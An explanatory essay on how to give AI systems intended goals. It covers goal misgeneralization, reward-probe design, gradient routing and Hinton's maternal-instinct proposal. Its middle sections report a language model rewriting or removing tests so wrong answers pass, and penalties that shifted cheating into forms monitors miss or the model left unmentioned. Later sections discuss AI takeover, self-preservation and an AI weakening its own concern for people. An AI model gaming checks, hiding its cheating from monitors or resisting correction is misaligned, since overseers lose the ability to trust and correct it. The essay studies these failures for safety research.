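### The pointers problem

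The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly. A mother whose son lives abroad wants him to be happy, but she sees only his messages and his face on a screen. His happiness is a latent variable, a quantity in her model of the world that she has to estimate from evidence.

The pointers problem is to work out what such a variable corresponds to in the world, or in an AI's own model of the world. Sometimes it corresponds to nothing, as when someone sincerely wants ghosts to be happy and an AI that tried to help would find no ghosts. Trees are easier, because the pattern they share recurs so often that even an AI with a very different model of the world would probably find the concept useful.

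Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little attention. The person ranks these worlds low if the pictures include a mass grave, but otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. The AI could conclude that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would not solve this, because they can't foresee all of an action's effects. Watching how people behave isn't enough either, because they can care about strangers whom their choices never affect, and no choice would reveal that care.

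The essay treats a person as an ideal reasoner with a fixed model of the world. Real people revise their concepts as they learn, and have some practice at deciding what to do when something they valued turns out not to exist. An AI might learn from how they do this, but it would still have to care about the result.

### The agent that missed the coin

Even a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, 10 in total, so the reward matched what the researchers wanted. But in the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

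The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent could still get through the levels, but it ran to the right-hand end and missed the coin. This is called goal misgeneralization, where a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers didn't intend. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not distinguish them.

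Placing the coin randomly in some of the training levels made the failure less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in just the last fifth of the level later went for the coin wherever it was. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on the new levels without any information about reward there.

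A chick that imprints on a red box makes a similar mistake. Researchers can fix the mistake in CoinRun by moving the coin because they know which two goals the agent might confuse. To do the same for welfare, they would have to think of everything that usually accompanies it in the training examples, such as people saying they are satisfied.

### Rewarding a fixed measurement

The simplest design rewards a fixed measurement of the outside world, such as whether a program passes its tests. Its closest biological counterpart is an innate detector, such as a circuit that responds to the smell or feel of a pup. The designer doesn't need to know how the network represents anything, but the network may learn unintended ways to score well on the measurement.

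In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine a list of whole numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model returned its answer as a short program, along with a second program that tested the answer, and received full reward if the answer passed. It could therefore cheat by rewriting the test so that any answer would pass.

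After some preparatory training, the model cheated on 4.7% of attempts. Reinforcement learning with this reward made it cheat on most of them. The team then added a monitor that detected tests rewritten to pass everything, and penalized the model whenever it returned one. The model stopped doing this, but on about 26% of attempts it removed the check that it had used each number only once. The monitor couldn't detect this, so someone relying on it might have thought the problem was solved.

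The researchers deliberately gave the monitor this blind spot, so the 26% is weak evidence of how often other systems cheat. But the experiment shows that a penalty can replace a detectable form of cheating with an undetectable one, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report on a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. In that run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

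Innate detectors are also easy to fool, but this rarely happens in nature. A mouse, for example, has few ways to get the smell and feel of a pup without finding one. But if a language model writes its own tests, it can pass them in many ways without doing the task, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever ways the model finds.

### Rewarding a learned predictor

Designers can also train a predictor of what people want and use its output as the reward. This predictor is usually a reward model, a network that learns from people's judgments of sample answers and then scores new ones. The closest counterpart in animals is Byrnes's learned predictor, which learns from an innate detector much as a reward model learns from people's judgments.

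A reward model can misgeneralize just as the CoinRun agent did. It is usually a large language model, so it can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which will score new answers incorrectly. A probe has fewer ways to fit the labels because it is much simpler. It also needs fewer labels if the network already represents the concept.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in Gemma 3, a Google language model with 12 billion parameters. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used web searches to check claims in Gemma's long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. The team then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's internal activity.

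When these probes flagged a claim, Gemma kept, retracted or corrected it. Two more probes estimated whether a retraction or correction had dealt with the error. The reward for reinforcement learning was their scores multiplied by ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. This is good evidence that probes can help catch errors, but weaker evidence that rewarding a probe's output gives a model a lasting preference for the truth.

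Gemma still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it had not simply become more cautious. Using probes to compute the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

In another test, the team generated 256 possible responses to each hallucination and selected one using either the probes or Gemma's own written ratings. The success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher with the probes. Gemma's internal activity therefore contained information about accuracy that was missing from its written ratings.

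The researchers used Gemini's verdicts both to train the probes and to measure the final result. They checked many verdicts by hand, but any mistakes Gemini made consistently could have affected both the training and the measurement.

### How training can raise the reward without changing the world

A probe reads the activity of a network, and training changes that network. Suppose an AI looks after patients and its reward is:

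r = w·h(x)

Here x is the situation, h(x) is the network's representation of it, and w contains the probe's weights. For example, h(x) might consist of two numbers, one for signs of comfort and one for signs of distress, and w might be (2, −1). The dot means multiplying each number in h(x) by its weight and adding the results.

For a lonely patient, h(x) is (0.3, 0.5), so the reward is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the AI arranges a visit from the patient's daughter, h(x) becomes (0.7, 0.3) and the reward rises to 2 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.3 = 1.1. But training could also raise the reward to 1.1 without a visit, by changing the network so that it represents the lonely patient as (0.7, 0.3).

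The second route can be easier because changing h only requires changing some of the network's parameters, while arranging a visit requires a series of correct actions. The gradient of r with respect to h is w, so if training follows that gradient, each update pushes h towards more apparent comfort and less apparent distress, whatever the patient's condition.

Designers could respond in at least three ways:

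| Method | Reward for the lonely patient if training changes h | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.1 | Training can directly push h towards a higher reward |
| Freeze h | 0.1 | The AI can look for situations that fool the frozen copy |
| Block gradients through h | Depends on how other training changes h | The meaning of h can drift |
| Retrain w on fresh labels | 0.1 if h still distinguishes the patients, 0.6 if it doesn't | Labels can be wrong, and h may have lost the information |

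Freezing h means saving a copy of the network before training and using that copy to calculate the reward. Changes to the working network then can't affect the score for the lonely patient. But the AI might learn to make the patient smile at a camera, which the frozen copy might represent as (0.9, 0.1). That would earn 1.7, more than a real visit. The AI can exploit a frozen predictor in this way because it is a fixed measurement of the outside world. The frozen copy also can't use anything the working network learns later.

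Blocking gradients means calculating the reward from the current h but treating that reward as a constant when updating the network. Most reinforcement learning of language models already treats the reward this way. With gradients blocked, training no longer pushes h directly towards a higher reward, but h can still change because the parameters that produce it also help choose actions. If learning another task happened to change the lonely patient's representation to (0.5, 0.2), the reward would rise to 0.8.

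To retrain w, people would check on the patients and provide new labels. Suppose they label the lonely patient 0.1 and the visited patient 1.1, but the network now represents both as (0.7, 0.3). No choice of w can give them different scores, and the best compromise is 0.6 for each. If h had a third number that still differed between the patients, a new w could use it to score them differently. In real networks, h has thousands of numbers, so retraining will often help, provided the labelers can tell how the patients really are.

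Prasad and colleagues froze h by calculating rewards from a copy of Gemma saved before reinforcement learning. They also required the model being trained to write readable responses, so that it couldn't score well on the probes with nonsense. When they later ran the same probes on the trained model, the probes were about as good at selecting successful corrections as they had been on the frozen copy. This suggests that h had not changed much in ways that mattered, but the reward never depended on the trained model's activity, so training did not directly reward distorting it.

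*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a preliminary run in which reinforcement learning left several models' internal activity almost unchanged and changed a probe's accuracy score by at most 0.002. Distillation, in which a model learns by imitating another, had changed internal activity much more. According to the paper, the reinforcement learning result doesn't support general conclusions about that kind of training, because a probe's accuracy on models that barely changed doesn't establish whether it would still work after a larger change. The models trained with reinforcement learning were also not rewarded based on the probe.

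Retraining w repeatedly seems practical. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates a model's expected reward with a linear probe and updates the probe during reinforcement learning. On one model, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the correct values, and none of the more complicated probes did better. This probe estimates the reward but doesn't provide it, so the model would gain less by misleading it.

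The need for outside labels is clearest in methods that don't use them. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to extract rewards from a model's internal states, including one that uses no external reward. Such a method may improve skills the model already has, but it provides no independent way to detect that h has stopped tracking the world. Animals are usually better protected against this error, because a mouse that follows a cry to an empty corner doesn't smell or touch a pup there.

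### Training a concept to form in a known place

A probe finds a concept after the network has learned it. Gradient routing, which Turner helped develop, tries to determine where the concept will form. Networks usually learn by calculating a gradient for each parameter, which indicates how a small change in that parameter would affect the error on a training example. Training then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask:

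change in parameter *i* = −η × *m*ᵢ(x) × *g*ᵢ(x)

Here η is the learning rate, *g*ᵢ(x) is the gradient for example x, and *m*ᵢ(x) is the mask. The example updates the parameter as usual when the mask is 1 and has no effect on it when the mask is 0.

Suppose two parameters each have a gradient of 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.1. Ordinary training would reduce both by 0.04. If the training example is about biology and the masks are 1 for the first parameter and 0 for the second, only the first changes. Both still contribute to the network's output, because the masks affect only the updates.

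Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), though they masked gradients passing back through the activity of chosen layers instead of the gradients of individual parameters. In one experiment, a network learned to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the pictures from them. The team routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate network that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4.

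They also trained a language model with 303 million parameters, and routed the word "California" to one number in the model's internal activity. After training, that number was also closely associated with words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Increasing the number made the model write about California. For a simple concept, then, designers can choose in advance where the model will represent it.

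Cloud and colleagues call the spread to related words absorption. Once the chosen region contains a useful feature, the network also uses it for related examples. This reduces errors on those examples, so training does less to make other regions learn the same feature. Absorption could be important for a concept like welfare, which people can label in only some of the cases where it matters.

Another experiment comes closer to setting a goal. An agent moved around a grid, where it was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The researchers could label which one it had reached only some of the time, and the agent could tell when a label would be available. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid ghosts when a label was available and go to nearby ghosts when one was not.

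Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing so that labeled visits to diamonds and ghosts updated separate modules, then used the diamond module to control the agent. With labels 5% of the time, this worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. But the grid had only 25 squares, and the method requires a module that can behave sensibly by itself. The results also depended heavily on which examples the researchers routed and where.

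Shilov, Cloud and colleagues later tested gradient routing on larger models in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), masking the gradients of parameters directly, as in the formula above. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, routed biology articles to a small set of parameters, and then set those parameters to zero. This removed more biology knowledge than leaving biology articles out of the training data, with the same performance on other subjects, probably because the filter missed some biology that absorption helped to collect in the routed parameters.

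The knowledge was also hard to restore. The model needed 92 million tokens, or pieces of words, of further training to relearn biology, while a model that had "forgotten" it through a standard method applied after training needed 13 million. Routing made training about 6% less efficient. In a separate experiment with two languages, less information leaked into the wrong parameters as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This trend is encouraging, but these models are tiny by current standards.

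*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes how to use masks in models divided into many "experts", only some of which are active at a time. Examples of hazardous knowledge update designated experts. General examples train the original experts while the designated ones are switched off. The aim is to move hazardous knowledge out of the original experts so that designers can remove it.

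Ward and colleagues applied routing to the arithmetic puzzles. They added two sets of neurons to Qwen3-8B, which they called "retain" and "forget". When the monitor flagged an attempt as cheating, only the forget neurons learned from it. Both sets learned from the other attempts. The team also trained the retain neurons separately on programming problems where cheating was impossible. At the end, they deleted the forget neurons.

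Before the deletion, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it almost never cheated, and on a version of the puzzles that didn't allow cheating, it solved about 16 percentage points more than before reinforcement learning. Cheating that the monitor couldn't detect did not become more common either. The monitor never affected the reward, so the model gained nothing by avoiding detection. Deleting the neurons wasn't enough by itself, since a model trained without routing still cheated about 22% of the time after the same deletion.

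This is the strongest of these results for current language models, but the method removed an unwanted behavior and did not install a goal. To make a system value welfare, designers would have to route enough examples of welfare to one part of it for the whole concept to form there, then make the system's choices depend on that part. Welfare is much harder to label than the word "California", and some of the concept could still form elsewhere.

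The closest biological counterpart to gradient routing is the chick's IMM, where the memory of the imprinted object reliably forms. The chick has no labels, but the object in front of it during the sensitive period is usually its mother, so timing may do much of what labels do in gradient routing.

### Where the comparison with genomes fails

A genome has to specify the innate parts of the brain before the animal learns anything, but designers can train a network first, search for a concept and then decide what to connect to it. Prasad and colleagues did this when they trained probes on a model that already represented the accuracy of its claims. Designers can also delete part of a network, test the result and restore it if the deletion was a mistake. Turner's argument therefore limits designers much less than it limits genes, at least once training has begun.

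A probe can predict a label from activity that the network doesn't use to make decisions, and it may fail in situations unlike the ones people labeled. To check that a representation affects the network's choices, designers have to change the representation and see whether the choices change too.

Language models also learn from human text first, so they have a detailed concept of welfare before reinforcement learning starts, whereas a ewe has to learn her lamb's smell while her drive to care for it is already active. The pointers problem should therefore be easier for ordinary concepts, since the model learned them from people's own descriptions. But the model and people might still disagree about unfamiliar cases, such as whether a drug that makes someone content with a bad life improves their welfare.

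Training a language model on text first also has a disadvantage. The model learns to predict text about welfare, cruelty and deception alike, and designers must later decide which of these concepts its choices should favour. In Byrnes's account, by contrast, an animal has innate reactions from the start of its learning, so its concepts acquire value as they form.

The largest difference between evolution and AI design may be how many failures each process can tolerate. Natural selection acted on parental behavior in enormous numbers of animals over millions of years. It also depended on whether young survived, which a parent couldn't improve just by changing how its brain represented them. Designers can run many experiments, but they have to judge most of them by measurements that a capable system might learn to satisfy without pursuing the intended goal.

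Evolution also left many errors in place, because a species can survive even if some parents reject their young. A company, by contrast, may run the same AI model for millions of people at once, so one mistake in the model's goals could affect all of them before anyone corrects it.

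## Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks. He expects AI to become much more intelligent than people and doubts that people could then keep it submissive. Instead, he proposes building AI that cares about people the way a mother cares about her baby.

Hinton compared mothers and babies to make a point about control before he proposed giving AI maternal instincts. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he was explaining how rarely a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and he called a baby controlling its mother the only good example he knew. He added that the two don't differ much in intelligence, and that it took a lot of evolution to make this control possible.

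By the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton had gone from using maternal instincts as an example to recommending them for AI. Egan reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton argued smart AI systems will soon adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," Hinton said. He also admitted that he didn't know how to build an AI with such instincts.

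Hinton explains his proposal most fully in an interview by Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He says technology executives picture themselves as the boss and AI as a brilliant assistant. Hinton reverses the roles: "we're the babies, and the super-intelligent AI is the mother." At the time, he had held this view for only a few months and had not read all the earlier work on it.

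Hinton kept returning to the idea in 2026. He repeated it on Canadian radio in February, according to TechCentral.ie, which also quotes him saying "you can't fire your mother." In late May he called for maternal instincts in AI at the Sana AI Summit in New York, according to TechNews 科技新報's *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). In October he spoke at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a news agency report of that talk, opens with the question of whether AI is like a tiger cub that will grow up and devour its owners.

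### The case for care over obedience

Hinton's argument starts from the premise that people will not be able to control a very capable AI. He expects an off switch to be useless because a sufficiently persuasive AI could talk the person in charge out of using it. People are safe from an AI capable of taking over only if it doesn't want to.

Cooperation based on exchange may not protect people either, since a superhuman AI might need nothing they can offer. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik explains that care is different because a father looking after a helpless infant extends his own interests to include the infant's, rather than trading one against the other. Gopnik doesn't discuss Hinton's proposal, but her point is probably the best reason to take parents as a model.

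Animals show that such a disposition is possible and doesn't require the two sides to be equals. Hinton notes that mothers want a disabled child to do as well as possible, even if the child will never be as capable as they are. Unlike evolution, designers can also choose which values to instill. In *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he argues that companies could decide what AI systems value, but that market competition now determines this instead.

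### Whether the care would last

A system that can rewrite its own code could delete its concern for people. In the interview with Zhao, Hinton replies that "it won't want to because it cares about us." He says most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts turned off because they know it would be bad for the baby. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a more general version of this argument in 2008. He argued that an agent judges a change to its goals by its current goals, so it will usually reject the change.

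The argument depends on how strong the care is. Suppose an AI values an outcome at:

value = *w* × people's welfare + progress on its other goals

Here *w* is how much the AI cares about people. If it keeps caring, people's welfare will be 10 and its other goals won't advance. If it deletes the caring, welfare will fall to 2 but its other goals will advance by 5. With *w* = 1, keeping the caring is worth 10 and deleting it is worth 7, so the AI keeps it. With *w* = 0.5, keeping it is worth 5 and deleting it is worth 6, so the AI deletes it. The numbers are invented, but they show why Hinton asks for "very strong" maternal instincts, since an AI that cared only moderately could have a reason to stop caring.

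By October 2026 Hinton seemed less sure. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, citing the news agency EFE, reports that at the Starmus festival he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would last in a system that can change its own code. This account is second-hand, and Hinton may have been describing a problem to solve rather than backing away from the idea. He also told The Telegraph there, "So we should make them so they really care about us."

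Even an AI that cares a great deal about people might fail to preserve that concern. It might change its code to become better at mathematics and accidentally weaken its concern for people. If it builds a more capable successor, it has to give that successor the same concern, which is the problem its own designers faced.

Hinton's example of the mother also combines the question of whether she would like to turn off her maternal instincts with the question of whether she would like to stop being annoyed by crying. An exhausted mother might refuse the first and be tempted by the second. The AI's equivalent of crying would be people's complaints, and a caring AI might conclude that it could look after people better if complaints bothered it less. If it made that change, it would still care about people, but they would have lost their main way of influencing it.

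As a fallback, Hinton expects that if one AI "mother" turned against people, the others would restrain it, since only a superintelligence could control another. That might work if such failures were rare and independent, but copies of one model would probably share the same flaw. Hinton also wants safeguards beyond maternal care, and in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We're creating alien beings’*).

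### What critics and others propose

Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded the AI company World Labs and is a longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN that his proposal was "the wrong way to frame it." Egan reports that she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and thinks nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. Hinton could share that goal and still doubt that people can enforce it against an AI much smarter than they are. But Li is right that the proposal threatens human agency. A baby's cries bring its mother, but she decides what to do, and she will take a knife away from a toddler however loudly he protests. Hinton's phrase at Ai4, "controlled by her baby", therefore overstates how much control a mother's care gives her child.

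Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI who runs the alignment company Softmax, would rather develop collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instill human values. His approach avoids casting people as babies, but it is less clear why an AI that no longer needed people would keep collaborating with them, unless it already cared about them or the relationship.

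Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, says he has been making a similar proposal for years. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn* quotes his description of "objective-driven AI", which can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within hardwired guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, but there would also be many simpler ones, such as not running people over. LeCun compares these guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals.

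LeCun calls Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own, but LeCun wants to hardwire submission into AI, whereas Hinton expects a smarter system to find ways around it. Some of LeCun's guardrails would be harder to build than others. Designers could use sensors to detect a person in front of a car, but empathy requires the AI to represent what someone feels and to give that representation the right influence on its choices.

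In her column, Gopnik reverses Hinton's roles, making people the caregivers and AI systems the children. She argues that parents already have an alignment problem because they raise intelligent beings who share many of their values but can also revise or reject them. If truly autonomous AI ever arrives, she says, people will have to help it develop its own goals. She is uneasy about building machines that suppress their goals to please their owners. In her view, a child who outgrows some of its parents' values can be a success, whereas Hinton would consider an AI that outgrew its concern for people a disaster.

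Others doubt that a machine could have maternal feelings. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* describes the philosopher Paul Thagard's view that the proposal is implausible. It includes a reply from researchers who agree but think the biochemistry of emotion is not the only obstacle. These researchers also object that simulated emotion is strategic. The doubt about feelings matters less if the proposal is about what an AI does and why, rather than what it feels. Killing galanin neurons impairs care in mice, but that doesn't mean every system that cares needs galanin. The objection about strategy is more serious, because an AI that showed concern only when it was useful might stop once it had enough power.

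TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as feminine. The biology partly supports this criticism, since fathers, virgin female mice and adoptive parents can also provide care. "Parental instincts" would fit the evidence better without weakening Hinton's argument.

### How well mothers fit the role

Hinton is right that evolution built many caring instincts into mothers, but much of this circuitry is active only in certain physiological states. In mice, the hormones of pregnancy prepare the circuit for care, and hunger can lead a virgin female to neglect or attack a pup. An AI has no hormones, so it need not inherit these particular weaknesses. But no known animal provides care under all conditions, so designers who want that from an AI can't copy it from an animal.

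Mothers can also be selective. A ewe nurses her own lamb and butts others away. An AI with a similar drive might protect its owner, or the company that made it, at everyone else's expense. Mouse mothers retrieve other females' pups as well as their own, so they would be a safer model in this respect. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, observes that human care, too, usually arises in close personal relationships and fits poorly with moral theories that treat everyone alike. Hinton needs an AI that cares about billions of strangers, and that kind of care is closer to a moral principle than to a mother's attachment.

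Parental care also changes as the young grow up. Mouse mothers wean their pups after about three weeks. Human parents usually go on loving their grown children but stop feeding them and making their decisions, because the children can manage without them. People might never be able to manage without a superintelligent AI. If its care faded on a schedule like a mouse's, people would lose that care while they still depended on it, but an AI whose care never changed might go on treating competent adults as infants.

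Hinton wants AI to care about people more than about itself. Natural selection does not consistently favor mothers who care about their young more than about themselves. When food is scarce, a female that abandons one litter may live to raise several more.

### Why parent and offspring disagree

In 1974 the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers showed that a mother and her young should be in partial conflict even when both gain from her care. Let *B* be the benefit to a pup of another week's milk, and *C* the cost to the mother's later offspring, measured in the same units. The mother is equally related to all her offspring, so selection favours nursing as long as *B* > *C*. The pup is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling, so selection favours demanding milk as long as *B* > *C*/2. With invented numbers:

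| Week | Benefit to the pup (*B*) | Cost to later offspring (*C*) | Mother favours nursing? | Pup favours nursing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | No | No |

The conflict occurs in the third week. If the later offspring have a different father, the pup is less closely related to them and the threshold drops to *C*/4, so the pup would still demand milk in the fourth week.

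Trivers pointed out that the young are too weak to take what they want by force, so they would be expected to use psychological tactics, such as crying as though they were hungrier than they are. Selection should then favour parents that don't always believe them. Hinton's analogy depends on the baby's control over its mother, but mothers have therefore evolved to resist some of that control.

An AI shares no genes with anyone, so Trivers's explanation of parent-offspring conflict doesn't apply to it. But the same arithmetic can apply if an AI values everyone equally and one of its users values himself twice as much as he values a stranger. The user will want the AI's help whenever the benefit to him is more than half the loss to others, while the AI will want to stop once the loss exceeds the benefit. When the benefit is more than half the loss but less than all of it, the AI should refuse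 him, and he may feel that it doesn't care.

Hinton tells Zhao that aligning AI with human values is impossible because people's values conflict. He compares it to trying to draw a line parallel to two lines that are at right angles. A maternal AI would face the same problem, since its "children" would disagree about what it should do for them.

### Making people the object of the drive

Maternal instincts would be good for an AI to have, but the proposal doesn't explain how to direct them at people. An AI has to learn the concept of "people", just as a ewe has to learn that of a particular lamb.

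Some of Hinton's other remarks suggest a method. In the Nobel interview, he compares training an AI to raising a child. Developers can reward and punish its behavior, but they influence it mainly through the behavior they show it. He would keep serial killers' diaries out of its early training, just as he wouldn't use them to teach a child to read. He told Zhao that choosing the data more carefully would help but wouldn't solve the whole problem.

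Good examples can teach an AI what caring behavior looks like, but they may not determine which goal it learns, as with the coin in CoinRun. The AI might care about people, or it might only want to please whoever is judging it.

Animals can also direct parental care at the wrong target. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick's gaping mouth and rapid calls trigger the same feeding response as the warbler's own brood does. An AI that recognized people by similarly crude signs might devote itself to simulated people who were easier to satisfy than real ones.

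Hinton suggests that countries set up research institutes, each with access to its own country's most capable AI. The institutes could test ways to make AI not want to take over and share the successful ones without revealing how their countries' best systems work. He thinks governments would cooperate because none of them wants AI to take control. To know which methods had succeeded, the institutes would need to distinguish an AI that cares about people from one that has only learned to act as if it does.
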